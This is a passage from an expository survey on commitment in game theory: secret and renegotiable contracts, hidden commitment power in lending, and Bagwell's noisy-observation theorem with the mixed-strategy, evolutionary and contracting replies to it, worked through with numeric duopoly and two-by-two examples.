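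The public contract works here because it sets a floor on what the manager will accept. It is a weaker commitment than the bonus in the original duopoly, and it costs the owner more because the owner cannot deduct its cost from the manager's salary.

### An outsider who cannot see the opponent's move

Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 model does not require private information about costs. One player moves first. The second player, who has a secret contract with an outsider, sees that move and responds, but the outsider sees only the response. For example, a bank may know how much capacity its borrower has built but not what the borrower's competitors have done.

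They illustrate this with a bargaining game in which a low offer is worth 1 to the responder, a high offer is worth 3, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the responder must pay the outsider a fee of 2 whenever it accepts an offer, it will refuse the low offer and accept the high one. The fee need not cost the responder anything overall, since an outsider who expects to collect 2 will pay up to 2 for the contract in advance.

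If the proposer makes the low offer, the responder would like to pay the outsider 0.5 to waive the fee, and then accept. An outsider who could see the low offer would agree, because otherwise there would be no deal and no fee. But this outsider cannot see the offer, and a responder with a high offer would also ask for a waiver. The outsider may refuse, so the responder's threat to reject low offers is credible. This outsider is therefore more useful to the responder than one who can see the offer.

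The same device fails when the contract requires the same action whatever the opponent does. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this with a game in which two players want to match each other's choices but prefer different ones, like two firms choosing between technical standards. The second firm could try to commit to its favourite standard through a contract with an outsider. But if the first firm has already chosen the other standard, the second would gain 1 by matching it, so it can offer the outsider an extra 0.5 for permission to switch. The outsider expects the same payment under the old contract whatever the first firm has chosen, so it gains by accepting. The contract is therefore renegotiated, and the first firm gets its favourite standard.

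Gerratana and Koçkesen work out exactly which outcomes remain possible in a class of games that includes markets where one firm chooses its output before the other. If there is only one Cournot equilibrium, the first firm must produce at least its Cournot output without making a loss, and the second must choose its most profitable response to the first firm's actual output. In the duopoly, the first firm therefore produces at least 4 units, and the second can earn up to 16, compared with 9 without a contract.

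The second firm can no longer get 20.25 by threatening to flood the market unless the first makes exactly 3 units, because a contract that depends only on the second firm's output cannot make it produce more when the first firm does. If the second firm makes 4.5 units, the first would therefore raise its own output from 3 to 3.75 without fear of punishment. The possibility of renegotiation rules out nothing further in this market.

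*Commitment without Reputation* extends the analysis to a broad class of games with private information. When contracts are secret, an outcome is possible if the second player responds in its own interest to what the first actually does, and the first gets at least what it can secure for itself. Renegotiation can raise the amount the first player can secure, because it removes some threats. In the entry game, B could use an unbreakable contract to threaten a fight whatever its costs, so A could secure only the 0 it gets by staying out. If the parties to the contract can renegotiate and B's costs are low with probability one half, A can secure an average of 0.5 by entering, so no secret contract will deter it.

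In all these arguments, the outsider can suspect the worst about an offer to renegotiate. This assumption is strong if some offers would make sense only in the situation that the outsider cannot observe. Gerratana and Koçkesen checked whether it mattered in the 2009 model by requiring more reasonable suspicions, and their results held with minor changes.

Contracts can also keep some force when both parties see everything, if they cannot freely transfer benefits to each other, according to Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), whom Gerratana and Koçkesen cite. *Entry deterrence via renegotiation-proof non-exclusive contracts* gives an example, also without private information, in which an incumbent manufacturer pays a retailer an allowance and sells it additional units below cost once the retailer's order is large enough.

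### When one side can simply break the contract

Renegotiation requires both parties to agree, but a party may also break a contract alone and accept the consequences. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a principal that offers a contract directly to the person it wants to influence, who does not know how much the principal would lose by breaking it. A principal with more to lose has more *commitment power*, because it will keep promises that others would break.

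In Li's main example, a company borrows from an investor. The company offers an interest rate, the investor decides how much to lend, and the company then repays or defaults. If it defaults, a court gives the investor the company's assets, whose value only the company knew in advance. Each unit lent is worth 2 to the company. The figures below are Li's multiplied by 100. Lending an amount i costs the investor i + i²/200, so an investor sure of repayment will lend 50 at 50% interest, or 20 at 20%.

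If the investor knows that the company has assets of at least 75, the company offers 50%, borrows 50 and repays 75, for a gain of 25. A company known to have assets of only 10 cannot credibly promise to repay more than that, so the best it can do is offer about 9.2% and borrow about 9.2, for a gain of 8.3.

Now suppose the investor cannot tell these companies apart. If the rich company made the same offer as before, the poor company would copy it. The poor company would borrow 50, default and lose its 10, for a gain of 90.

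In some equilibria, both companies make the same offer and only the rich one repays. Suppose four companies in five are rich and all offer 50% interest. An extra unit of lending has an 80% chance of earning 0.5 in interest and a 20% chance of being lost, so the investor lends 20. The rich company repays 30 and the poor one gives up its assets of 10. Both do better than a company known to be poor, and the investor does better too.

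| | Amount lent | Rich company's gain | Poor company's gain | Investor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer 50%, only the rich company repays | 20 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Both offer 9.2% and repay | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

Li nevertheless rules out the first outcome with the *Intuitive Criterion*, a test that the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. The test applies when a player makes an unexpected offer. If one type of player would lose by making the offer whatever the other side believed, and another type could gain, the other side must assume that the first type did not make it.

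Suppose a company unexpectedly offers 19%. Even an investor certain of repayment would lend at most 19. A poor company would default as before and gain 2 × 19 − 10 = 28, which is less than the 30 it was already getting. A rich company would repay and gain 15.4, which is more than 10. The investor should therefore conclude that the company is rich and lend 19. But then every rich company would make this offer, so the original equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium.

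The same reasoning rules out any arrangement in which some companies repay and others default on the same terms. A company that plans to repay cares about the interest rate, while one that plans to default cares only about how much it can borrow, so the first can always show that it plans to repay by accepting a slightly smaller loan at a much lower rate. Only the outcome in the second row of the table remains. It passes the test because a poor company would gain at least as much as a rich one from any better loan, so an investor can attribute any unexpected offer to a poor company.

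Li proves more generally that, under the model's assumptions, every type of principal earns what the type with the least commitment power would earn if everyone knew its type. The proportion of weak types does not matter, so one poor company in a thousand has the same effect as one in five. A version of the result also covers breaches that destroy value, such as a government agency refusing to pay a supplier and incurring a fine that compensates nobody.

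The result depends heavily on the Intuitive Criterion. In the example, the criterion eliminates an outcome that both companies and the investor prefer, because of an offer that looks attractive only while everyone else keeps to the old terms. The rich company then gains 8.3, less than it had before anyone tried to stand out. Koçkesen and Ok used similar reasoning to argue that an opponent should take the costly hiring of a delegate as a sign of toughness. Drawing inferences from an unexpected choice strengthened commitment in their case but destroys it here. Li's theorem does not address the empirical question of whether real investors reason this way.

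If they do, information about the principal helps only when it rules out the worst case. A report that raises the probability that the company is rich from 80% to 99% changes nothing. If an auditor can certify that the company has assets of at least 30, it can offer about 24% and gain 18.3, however much more it owns. Li applies this to credit ratings. When finer ratings cost more to produce, the best system sorts borrowers into bands, and each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its band.

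### Relationships that continue

In earlier models of principals with private information and limited commitment, by contrast, that information does affect the contract (Halac 2012; Li and Matouschek 2013; Fahn and Klein 2019). The parties in these models deal with each other repeatedly, and the principal keeps its promises to avoid losing the value of future dealings.

Li points out that these papers also choose between equilibria differently, looking for the one that is best for the principal or for the parties together. That difference could matter even without repetition. In the debt example, the same approach would reject the outcome in which everyone offers 9.2%, because everyone does better when all companies offer 50% and only the rich ones repay. The disagreement is therefore not clear evidence that repetition makes hidden commitment power valuable.

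Continuing relationships also create opportunities for breach. In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a seller who privately knows its costs and deals repeatedly with the same buyer. Legal remedies and the threat of ending the relationship discourage breach, but a high-cost seller may be tempted to accept large orders at high prices early on and break the contract later.

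Reputation can sometimes replace a contract. A monopolist that faces a series of possible entrants, rather than the single one in the entry game, may fight the early ones to discourage the rest. Dilmé and Kolb show that a longer series strengthens this incentive but also gives entrants more information about the monopolist, which makes a reputation harder to maintain. They find that the monopolist can still deter entry completely in very long games, but only under certain conditions.

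## Noisy observation and the mixed-strategy reply (1992 to 1997)

Even if a contract is public and nobody can change it, opponents may misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. The argument first circulated in a 1992 working paper. Suppose an owner in the duopoly hires a manager on a bonus of 3 per unit, and the rival learns of this from a trade newspaper whose reports of such contracts are correct 95% of the time. By this argument, the 5% chance of error is enough to eliminate the owner's advantage from committing first.

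The *noise rate*, written ε, is the probability that the follower's signal shows the wrong action. The follower knows ε but cannot tell whether a particular signal is wrong. Unless stated otherwise, ε is below one half and is the same whichever action the leader chose.

### Bagwell's theorem

Bagwell compared a game in which both sides act without seeing the other's choice with one in which the leader moves first and the follower receives a noisy signal of the leader's action. Bagwell proved that, under three conditions, the two games have exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes, however small the noise rate is, as long as it is not zero. There must be finitely many actions and signals, and every signal must be possible after every action (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck 2026, *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*). The follower must also have exactly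 one best response to each of the leader's actions (Huck and Müller 1998, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*).

The proof starts with an equilibrium of the noisy game in which the leader chooses some action *a* for certain. In equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so it is sure of *a* before it sees any signal. Every signal can follow *a*, so no signal contradicts this belief, and Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged. The follower therefore plays *b*, its only best response to *a*, after every signal. The leader knows it will face *b* whatever it does, so *a* must be a best response to *b*. Since *a* and *b* are best responses to each other, they form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

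Conversely, any pure-strategy equilibrium of the simultaneous game is also an equilibrium when the follower sees only a noisy signal of the leader's action. If the follower plays its equilibrium action after every signal, the leader cannot influence it and has no reason to deviate. The follower is sure what the leader has done, so it has no reason to deviate either.

Katz's argument about secret contracts had the same structure, except that here the opponent may well see evidence of a change but dismisses it as noise.

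### Bagwell's example

Bagwell illustrated the theorem with a small game. The payoffs below list the leader's first and are reproduced in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The actions have the same labels as in the earlier two-by-two game.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays C** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| **Leader plays L** | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |

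If neither side sees the other's choice, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader plays L, the follower answers with F, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time, and both sides expect the leader to play L. If the follower sees the signal C, it concludes that the signal is wrong and plays F, which gives it 2 against L, while C would give it only 1. The leader can then get 6 by playing C, because the follower will almost certainly see the correct signal but ignore it. A follower who understands this incentive cannot be sure that the leader will play L, so the only equilibrium in pure strategies is (C, C).

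### Why slight noise differs from none

A little noise changes the players' payoffs only slightly but changes the prediction a lot, because the Stackelberg outcome depends on a tie. With perfect observation, a follower who expects the leader to choose L gets 2 from playing F whatever it sees. It also gets 2 from planning to play F after L and C after C, because it expects never to see C. Only the second plan gives the leader a reason to choose L.

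With noise, the follower sometimes has to carry out the second part of the plan even though the leader has played L. Each time, its payoff falls by 1, so its expected payoff is 2 − ε if it follows the plan and 2 if it ignores the signal. If ε is one in a thousand, the follower loses only 0.001 by following the signal. But in an exact equilibrium it accepts no avoidable loss, so it ignores the signal, and the leader no longer has a reason to choose L.

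Noise also helps sustain the Cournot outcome. With perfect observation, (C, C) is a Nash equilibrium only because the follower threatens to answer L with C, against its own interest. Subgame perfection rules this out. With noise, a follower who expects C can see the signal L and reasonably attribute it to error, so ignoring the signal is no longer an empty threat. Greinecker and colleagues point out that even *sequential equilibrium*, which extends the logic of subgame perfection to games where players cannot see everything, rules out none of the Nash equilibria in Bagwell's model.

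### What the conditions exclude

The theorem depends on the follower having a single best response. In the two-by-two game of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the payoffs, with the leader's first, are 6 and 6 from (C, C), 10 and 4 from (C, F), 4 and 1 from (L, C), and 7 and 2 from (L, F). Suppose the follower's payoff from (L, C) were 2 instead of 1. A follower who was sure of L would then be indifferent between C and F, and could follow the signal without lowering its payoff. The leader would earn 7 − 3ε on average from L and 6 + 4ε from C, so it would choose L for certain whenever ε was below 1/7.

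The condition that every signal can follow every action matters more in practice. In the original version of the same game, suppose the newspaper always reports a bonus that exists, but when there is none, it falsely reports one with probability ε. A report of no bonus then proves there is none, and the rival will act on it. An owner who pays the bonus (L) earns 7. One who does not (C) earns 6 if the report is correct and 10 if it is wrong, for an average of 6 + 4ε. The owner therefore pays the bonus as long as ε is no more than a quarter, and the Stackelberg outcome is an equilibrium in pure strategies.

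If the newspaper instead never invents a bonus but sometimes misses one, a report of no bonus doesn't prove that the owner failed to pay it. A rival who is sure that the owner pays the bonus will ignore such a report, so the owner will stop paying. To commit without randomising, the owner therefore needs an observer who always recognises a kept commitment, even if that observer sometimes misses a broken one.

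### The equilibria that Bagwell set aside

The best-known reply to Bagwell is *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* by van Damme and Hurkens (1997), which began as a discussion paper in 1994. They showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. If the leader may choose at random, the game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Oechssler and Schlag (1997) note in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* that Bagwell knew the example had mixed equilibria, but Bagwell based the main claim on the pure one. Huck and Müller quote van Damme and Hurkens's objection that the restriction to pure strategies "is not compelling".

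Every equilibrium of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game can be worked out by hand. Let *q* be the probability that the leader plays C. Let *x* be the probability that the follower plays F after the signal L, and *y* the probability that it plays F after the signal C.

If the leader plays L, the follower receives the signal L with probability 1 − ε and the signal C with probability ε. The leader's expected payoff is therefore

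4 + 3[(1 − ε)x + εy].

If the leader plays C, the signals are the other way round and its expected payoff is

6 + 4[εx + (1 − ε)y].

Subtracting the second from the first gives the leader's gain from playing L instead of C:

(3 − 7ε)x − (4 − 7ε)y − 2.

When ε is above 1/7, this is negative for every possible *x* and *y*. The leader then prefers C however the follower responds to the signals, and only (C, C) remains.

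When ε is below 1/7, more equilibria are possible. By Bagwell's proof, the outcome must be (C, C) if the leader plays a pure strategy. In any other equilibrium the leader randomizes between L and C, so it must be indifferent between them, and the expression above must equal zero.

The follower prefers F when it thinks the probability of L is above 2/3. The signal L always makes L look more likely than the signal C does, so a follower willing to play F after the signal C must strictly prefer F after the signal L. This leaves two cases.

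In one case, the follower always plays F after the signal L (*x* = 1) and chooses at random after the signal C. For the leader to be indifferent, the follower must answer the signal C with F with probability

y = (1 − 7ε)/(4 − 7ε).

For the follower to be indifferent after the signal C, the probability of L must be exactly 2/3, so a wrong signal must be twice as likely as a correct one. This means that (1 − q)ε = 2q(1 − ε), which gives

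q = ε/(2 − ε).

As ε goes to zero, the leader plays L almost all the time and the follower almost always answers with F. Van Damme and Hurkens call this the *noisy Stackelberg equilibrium*.

In the other case, the follower always plays C after the signal C (*y* = 0) and chooses at random after the signal L. The leader is indifferent if the follower answers the signal L with F with probability

x = 2/(3 − 7ε).

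The follower is indifferent after the signal L if a correct signal is twice as likely as a wrong one, so that (1 − q)(1 − ε) = 2qε and

q = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

As ε goes to zero, the leader plays C almost all the time. With a noise rate of 5%, the three equilibria are as follows.

| | Leader plays C | Follower plays F after signal L | Follower plays F after signal C | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
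|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stackelberg | 2.6% | 100% | 17.8% | 6.88 | 2.05 |
| Second mixed equilibrium | 90.5% | 75.5% | 0% | 6.15 | 5.52 |
| (C, C) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 | 6 |

Commitment is worth 1 to the leader under perfect observation. The leader keeps about 88% of that value in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and none of it in Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium.

### How much noise a commitment can stand

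In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium the leader earns 7 − 9ε/(4 − 7ε), where ε is the noise rate. This payoff falls gradually as noise increases, from about 6.98 at 1% to 6.73 at 10% and 6.57 just below the threshold of 1/7 (about 14%). Above the threshold it drops to 6, and the commitment no longer has any value.

In the second mixed equilibrium, noise helps the leader. The leader's payoff is 6 + 8ε/(3 − 7ε), which rises from 6 to the same 6.57 at the threshold. The leader mostly plays C, and as noise increases, the follower more often mistakes C for L and lets the leader have 10.

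The threshold is the noise rate at which commitment would stop benefiting the leader even if the follower believed every signal. The leader would then get 7 − 3ε from L and 6 + 4ε from C, which are equal at ε = 1/7. In games with the same structure, the threshold is the commitment value divided by the sum of what the leader gains from the follower's switch from C to F when the leader plays L and what it gains from the same switch when it plays C. Here that is 1/(3 + 4). The threshold is therefore lower when the leader has more to gain from being mistaken for someone who is committed.

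In Bagwell's example, the threshold is 1/(2 + 2), or a quarter. When ε is below the threshold, Oechssler and Schlag's formulas give a noisy Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader plays L with probability 1 − ε and the follower answers the signal C with F with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). If the signal is right 99% of the time, the leader plays L 99% of the time and earns about 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation. In the second mixed equilibrium, the leader plays L only 1% of the time.

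Turocy found the same threshold by computing every equilibrium of the example for a range of noise rates. When the signal is right exactly three quarters of the time, any probability of L between 1/4 and 3/4 is part of an equilibrium, and the two mixed equilibria become the ends of this range. The leader's advantage also returns if the signal is right less than a quarter of the time, because a signal that is usually wrong can be as informative as one that is usually right.

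### Why a little randomness makes the signal worth heeding

Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal. Suppose the noise rate is 5% and the two sides play 780 times. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays C in about 20 games and L in the other 760. The follower sees the signal C in 57 games. The signal is wrong in 38 of them, where the leader played L, and correct in the other 19.

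One in three of these signals is therefore correct, which is just enough to make the follower willing to respond with C. If the leader had played L in all 780 games, the follower would have seen the signal C in 39 of them, all false alarms, and would have been right to ignore it. When a leader is completely reliable, the follower has no reason to check, so the leader has no reason to stay reliable.

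The follower's uncertainty can come from mistakes as well as from deliberate randomising. Adolph (1996), cited by Oechssler and Schlag, showed that commitment is restored if players also make mistakes in carrying out their choices. In the example above, suppose the leader means to play L but plays C by accident more than 2.6% of the time. The follower will then believe the signal C, and the leader will strictly prefer to aim for L. If the leader is equally prone to play L by accident when it means to play C, mistakes in more than about 9.5% of games also eliminate (C, C), because the follower will then believe the signal L even if it expected the leader to play C.

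Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, questions whether the follower should be so certain. In Kim's example, a worker's output matches their effort 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise falls one unit short. If the employer expects a particular level of effort and sees output one unit lower, then under standard theory the employer must remain certain that the worker made the expected effort and was unlucky. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the worker made less effort.

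Kim therefore proposes that players need not apply Bayes' rule to a signal that would be very improbable if the other side had done what they expected. A follower who expects L may then answer a signal of C with C, and the leader can play L for certain. This makes the Stackelberg outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because a follower who expects C may still dismiss a signal of L, so (C, C) remains an equilibrium too. The result also depends on the threshold for "very improbable". If the noise rate is above it, Bagwell's argument applies again.

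Kim's example is persuasive mainly because a real employer would never have been completely certain about the worker. If the follower has even a small doubt about the leader, Bayesian reasoning can lead it to heed the signal. Bagwell's proof fails once the doubt is large enough for this, and the more accurate the signal, the less doubt is needed. A prior doubt of 2.6% is enough with 5% noise, and about 0.005% is enough with 0.01% noise.

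### More players and more actions

In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the mixed-strategy reply well beyond two-by-two games, to games with several leaders and followers. They found that even the smallest amount of noise may eliminate some subgame-perfect outcomes in pure strategies. But for generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without exact coincidences such as ties, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game is always close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with slight noise. If the noiseless game has only one subgame-perfect outcome, the game with slight noise must therefore have an equilibrium outcome close to it.

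Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, explains the mathematics behind this. In a table of each player's complete plans and the resulting payoffs, the noisy game looks almost the same as the game without noise. Each connected set of equilibria has a whole number called its *index*. If the index is not zero, the game still has an equilibrium near that set after any small change in the payoffs. Güth and colleagues showed that the set of equilibria leading to the Stackelberg outcome has a non-zero index.

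Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game shows what such a set looks like. Without noise, the leader plays L with certainty as long as the follower would answer C with F no more than a quarter of the time, because C then gives the leader at most 6 + 4 × ¼ = 7. Every such response by the follower belongs to an equilibrium with the Stackelberg outcome. Slight noise eliminates all these equilibria except one close to the end of the set, where the follower answers C with F almost a quarter of the time. So the outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the noise disappears, but the follower remains more lenient after the signal C than subgame perfection requires. This makes little difference to the outcome because the follower hardly ever sees that signal.

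When firms can choose any output instead of one of two, the size of errors matters as well as their frequency. Greinecker and colleagues discuss a model by Giovanni Maggi (1999) in which the signal always falls within a limited range around the leader's actual output, and extreme errors are rare. Maggi found that the Cournot outcome is again the only one possible in pure strategies, even though the signal would now prove that the leader had deviated if the deviation were large.

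The reason is that the leader can deviate by a small amount. Suppose the leader in the duopoly is expected to make 6 units, the rival makes 3, and the signal is never off by more than 0.2. If the likelihood of an error falls linearly to zero at 0.2, a leader who makes 0.01 units less gains about 0.03 in profit and produces a signal that 6 units could not have produced about once in 800 times. With a cut of 0.001 units, the gain is about 0.003 and the risk is one in 80,000. The risk shrinks much faster than the gain, so some small cut is always worthwhile, and the expectation that the leader will make exactly 6 units cannot hold.

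But Greinecker and colleagues show that the Cournot outcome is not an equilibrium either if errors are small enough and the follower must respond sensibly to every signal. A signal close to 6 can then come only from an output close to 6, so the follower must respond with about 3 units even if it had expected the leader to make 4. The leader can therefore get close to its Stackelberg profit of 18 by making 6 units, so it must earn at least about that much in any sequential equilibrium. Since Maggi's result rules out a pure equilibrium of this kind, at least one firm must be choosing at random. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, any signal could be an error, so the leader's advantage is only one of three possibilities.

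### An indifferent leader

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium of the two-by-two game, the leader has no positive reason to play its equilibrium mix. With 5% noise, it earns 6.88 from either L or C, so it would do just as well playing C half the time, or always. The equilibrium requires it to play C with probability exactly 1/39. If the follower expected C less often, it would ignore the signals, and the leader would prefer C. If the follower expected C slightly more often, it would answer every C signal with C, and the leader would prefer L.

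The probabilities also respond to incentives in a counterintuitive way. The leader's randomising has to keep the follower indifferent, so the probability of C depends only on the noise rate and the follower's payoffs. If the leader's payoff from (C, F) rose from 10 to 12, C would be more tempting, but the leader would still play it 2.6% of the time in the new equilibrium. The follower would instead change its behaviour, answering the signal C with F about 10% of the time rather than 18%.

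For the owner in the duopoly, this would mean deciding by lottery whether to hire the manager with the bonus, and the rival would have to know the odds. Huck and Müller mention another interpretation, in which the probabilities are the shares of a population whose members each make a definite choice. One owner in 39 might always hire an ordinary manager, and the rival might not know which kind of owner it faces. No owner then needs a lottery, but both kinds earn the same, so the equilibrium itself doesn't explain why the share should stay at one in 39.

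The Cournot outcome does not have this weakness. Oechssler and Schlag point out that (C, C) is a *strict* equilibrium, meaning each player would lose by changing its strategy alone. A leader who switched to L would get 4 instead of 6. A follower who started to answer the signal L with F would lose 2 each time the signal was wrong, or 0.1 on average with 5% noise. The average loss falls to 0.02 with 1% noise, so the follower loses less by starting to believe a more accurate signal.

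## Which equilibrium to expect, and where the mixed-strategy reply fails (1997 to 2019)

In Bagwell's example, the leader keeps nearly all of its commitment value in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and little or none in the other two equilibria. Whether commitment survives slight noise therefore depends on which equilibrium people would play.

### Choosing an equilibrium by reasoning alone

Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players would settle on the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. They used a selection theory, a procedure that picks one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. It combines parts of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory with parts of Harsanyi's 1995 theory. The 1988 theory selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone if there is one, and otherwise the less risky one, while the 1995 theory uses risk alone. The difference hardly matters here because the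 leader prefers the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and the follower prefers Cournot, so neither equilibrium is better for both.

Harsanyi and Selten assessed risk with a thought experiment called the *tracing procedure*. Players start with rough guesses about each other and choose their best responses. They then gradually replace the guesses with the other player's actual plans.

The procedure compares the noisy Stackelberg and Cournot equilibria in Bagwell's example with a noise rate of 1%. At first, neither player has any idea which of the two equilibria the other has in mind.

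- A follower in this position would heed the signal unless it thought the chance of L was below 1%. The leader therefore guesses that the follower will almost certainly heed the signal, and plans to play L.
- A leader in this position would choose C, which is better in the Cournot equilibrium and no worse in the other. The follower therefore guesses C, and plans to play C whatever it sees.

These plans conflict, so one player has to give way. The follower heeds the signal once it puts more than 1% weight on the leader's real plan, while the leader abandons L only if it puts nearly 50% weight on the follower's original plan. The follower therefore gives way first, and the procedure ends at the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. If the noise rate is above about 15%, the leader gives way first and the procedure selects Cournot, even though the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium exists for noise rates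 up to 25%.

### Populations that learn or imitate

Few people reason like this. Oechssler and Schlag instead asked where large populations of leaders and followers would end up if their members gradually moved towards strategies that did better, and found that the answer depends on how the members adjust.

One process they studied is the *replicator dynamic*, in which a strategy spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the population's average. It approximates several kinds of learning and imitation. Without noise, the Stackelberg outcome attracts nearby populations, while a population near the Cournot outcome stays near it but need not return to it after a disturbance. With noise, the Cournot outcome attracts nearby populations too, and the range of populations it attracts remains sizeable however small the noise becomes.

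This happens because leaders learn faster than followers. Suppose almost all followers ignore the signal and 10% of leaders play L. Each of those leaders loses 1 in every game by not playing C. A follower who ignores the signal loses 1 only when matched with one of those leaders, which averages 0.1 per game. As leaders give up on L, followers have even less reason to start paying attention to the signal.

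The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is less secure under this process. When nearly all leaders play L, followers stop acting on the signal. More leaders then play C, and followers start acting on the signal again. Under the standard replicator dynamic, the population circles the equilibrium without settling on it. Under a variant that biologists use, which divides growth rates by the average payoff, nearby populations converge to it.

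Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations in which people occasionally switch strategy at random. As these switches become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at Cournot if it has more than 1/ε members on each side (more than 100 with 1% noise). If one leader in a population that large switches to L, a signal of L is still more likely to be false than true, so followers keep ignoring it. Leaving Cournot takes at least two simultaneous switches, while a series of single switches is enough to leave the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

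Only one of the processes clearly favours the leader. In the *continuous best response dynamic*, a small fraction of people at each moment switch to the best response to what everyone is currently doing. Followers then start acting on the signal as soon as more than a fraction ε of leaders play L, however little they gain by it. As the noise vanishes, almost every starting point leads to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. But this dynamic requires people to know the exact mix of strategies in the other population, which they could not learn from a limited number of encounters. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000), concludes that almost all the processes can lead to Cournot, and that many lead only there.

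### Taking an unlikely signal seriously

A follower who expects C but sees the signal L might reason that the leader would have chosen L only in the hope that the follower would notice and play F. This is forward induction, which Koçkesen and Ok applied to the costly hiring of a delegate. It works best when the follower sees something that could not have happened by accident, but with noise, a signal of L can always be an accident.

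Kim avoids this by proposing to suspend Bayes' rule after very improbable signals, so that the follower may conclude that the leader deviated on purpose. In support, Kim cites experiments in which people departed from Bayes' rule most often after rare events.

This approach allows too many outcomes. Kim proves that, with slight noise, the leader can take any action in equilibrium if that action earns it more than it could get against the harshest response the follower could justify by some belief.

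For example, suppose the duopolists choose outputs in tenths of a unit, and everyone expects the leader to make 2 units. The follower makes 5 units if the signal is 2. Any other signal is so improbable that the follower may believe anything when it sees one. In this equilibrium it assumes the leader is making nothing, so it makes 6 units. The leader then earns about 10 from making 2 units and at most about 9 from any other output, so it makes 2, although it would have earned 16 in the Cournot outcome. In the same way, any output from 1.8 to 10.2 units can be an equilibrium.

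Kim also shows that the Stackelberg outcome can survive however low the cutoff for "very improbable" is set, provided that actions are unlimited and extreme signals are possible. This requires the follower to be able to respond to an extremely unlikely signal with a punishment of unlimited severity, a condition that Kim admits is too strong.

### What "generic" leaves out

Even if nobody can say which equilibrium people will play, it matters whether an equilibrium like the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium exists. Güth and colleagues prove that one exists, even with many leaders and followers, but their proof holds only for generic payoffs.

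Leaving out ties limits how well the theorem applies to markets. The chance of a tie would be zero if each payoff were drawn at random from a continuous range, but people in markets create ties on purpose. A seller who knows what a customer is willing to pay will raise the price until the customer is almost indifferent between buying and not buying. The theorem also covers only games with finitely many actions, while prices come from a continuous range.

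### When the leader has to buy its commitment

*Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) showed that this exclusion matters. In its model, the leader can take an action only after buying an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game, the leader gets 7 from (L, F) and 6 from (C, C). Suppose that playing L requires a machine that only one supplier makes, at no cost to the supplier, and that the follower cannot see the machine's price.

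If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the machine is worth 1 to the leader. The supplier charges 1, taking the entire commitment value, and the leader buys the machine and plays L.

Suppose the follower's signal is wrong 5% of the time. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays L with probability 38/39 and C otherwise. The leader is willing to mix only if the machine costs exactly what it is worth, given how the follower responds to the signals.

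Suppose the machine's price were 0.5. The supplier would sell the machine 38 times out of 39 and earn about 0.487 per game. If it cut the price to 0.49, the follower would not see the cut and would respond to signals as before, so the machine would be worth just as much to the leader. The leader would then strictly prefer L and buy every time, and the supplier would earn 0.49 per game. The equilibrium fails because the leader is no longer indifferent.

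The same argument rules out every price above zero, because a tiny price cut always makes an uncertain sale certain. At a price of zero, the supplier gains nothing from selling more often, so the leader can keep randomising. Bhaskar calls this a *generalized indifference principle*, meaning that when a player randomises, the suppliers must be indifferent too.

As the noise vanishes, the players' actions approach (L, F), but the supplier's profit stays at 0, whereas under perfect observation it is 1. The leader gets almost 7 instead of 6, so slight noise transfers the commitment value from the supplier to the leader. The supplier also earns nothing in the Cournot equilibrium, because the leader does not buy the machine. Therefore, no equilibrium with slight noise comes close to the perfect-observation outcome when that outcome includes the supplier's profit.

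An earlier version, *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* (Bhaskar, 2005), found that the problem does not arise if the outcome does not depend on commitment, or if the supplier has no monopoly power and already sells at cost.

The principle also applies when different suppliers provide the inputs for different actions. *Games Played in a Contracting Environment* (Bhaskar, 2005) gives an example in which two players each get 1 if both choose one action, 2 if both choose another, and nothing if their choices differ. Each action requires an input from a different monopolist. If the players coordinate on either action, their suppliers charge the full value of matching and the players keep nothing. If they randomise, the suppliers undercut each other until prices fall to cost, and each player keeps 2/3 on average, even though they sometimes fail to match.

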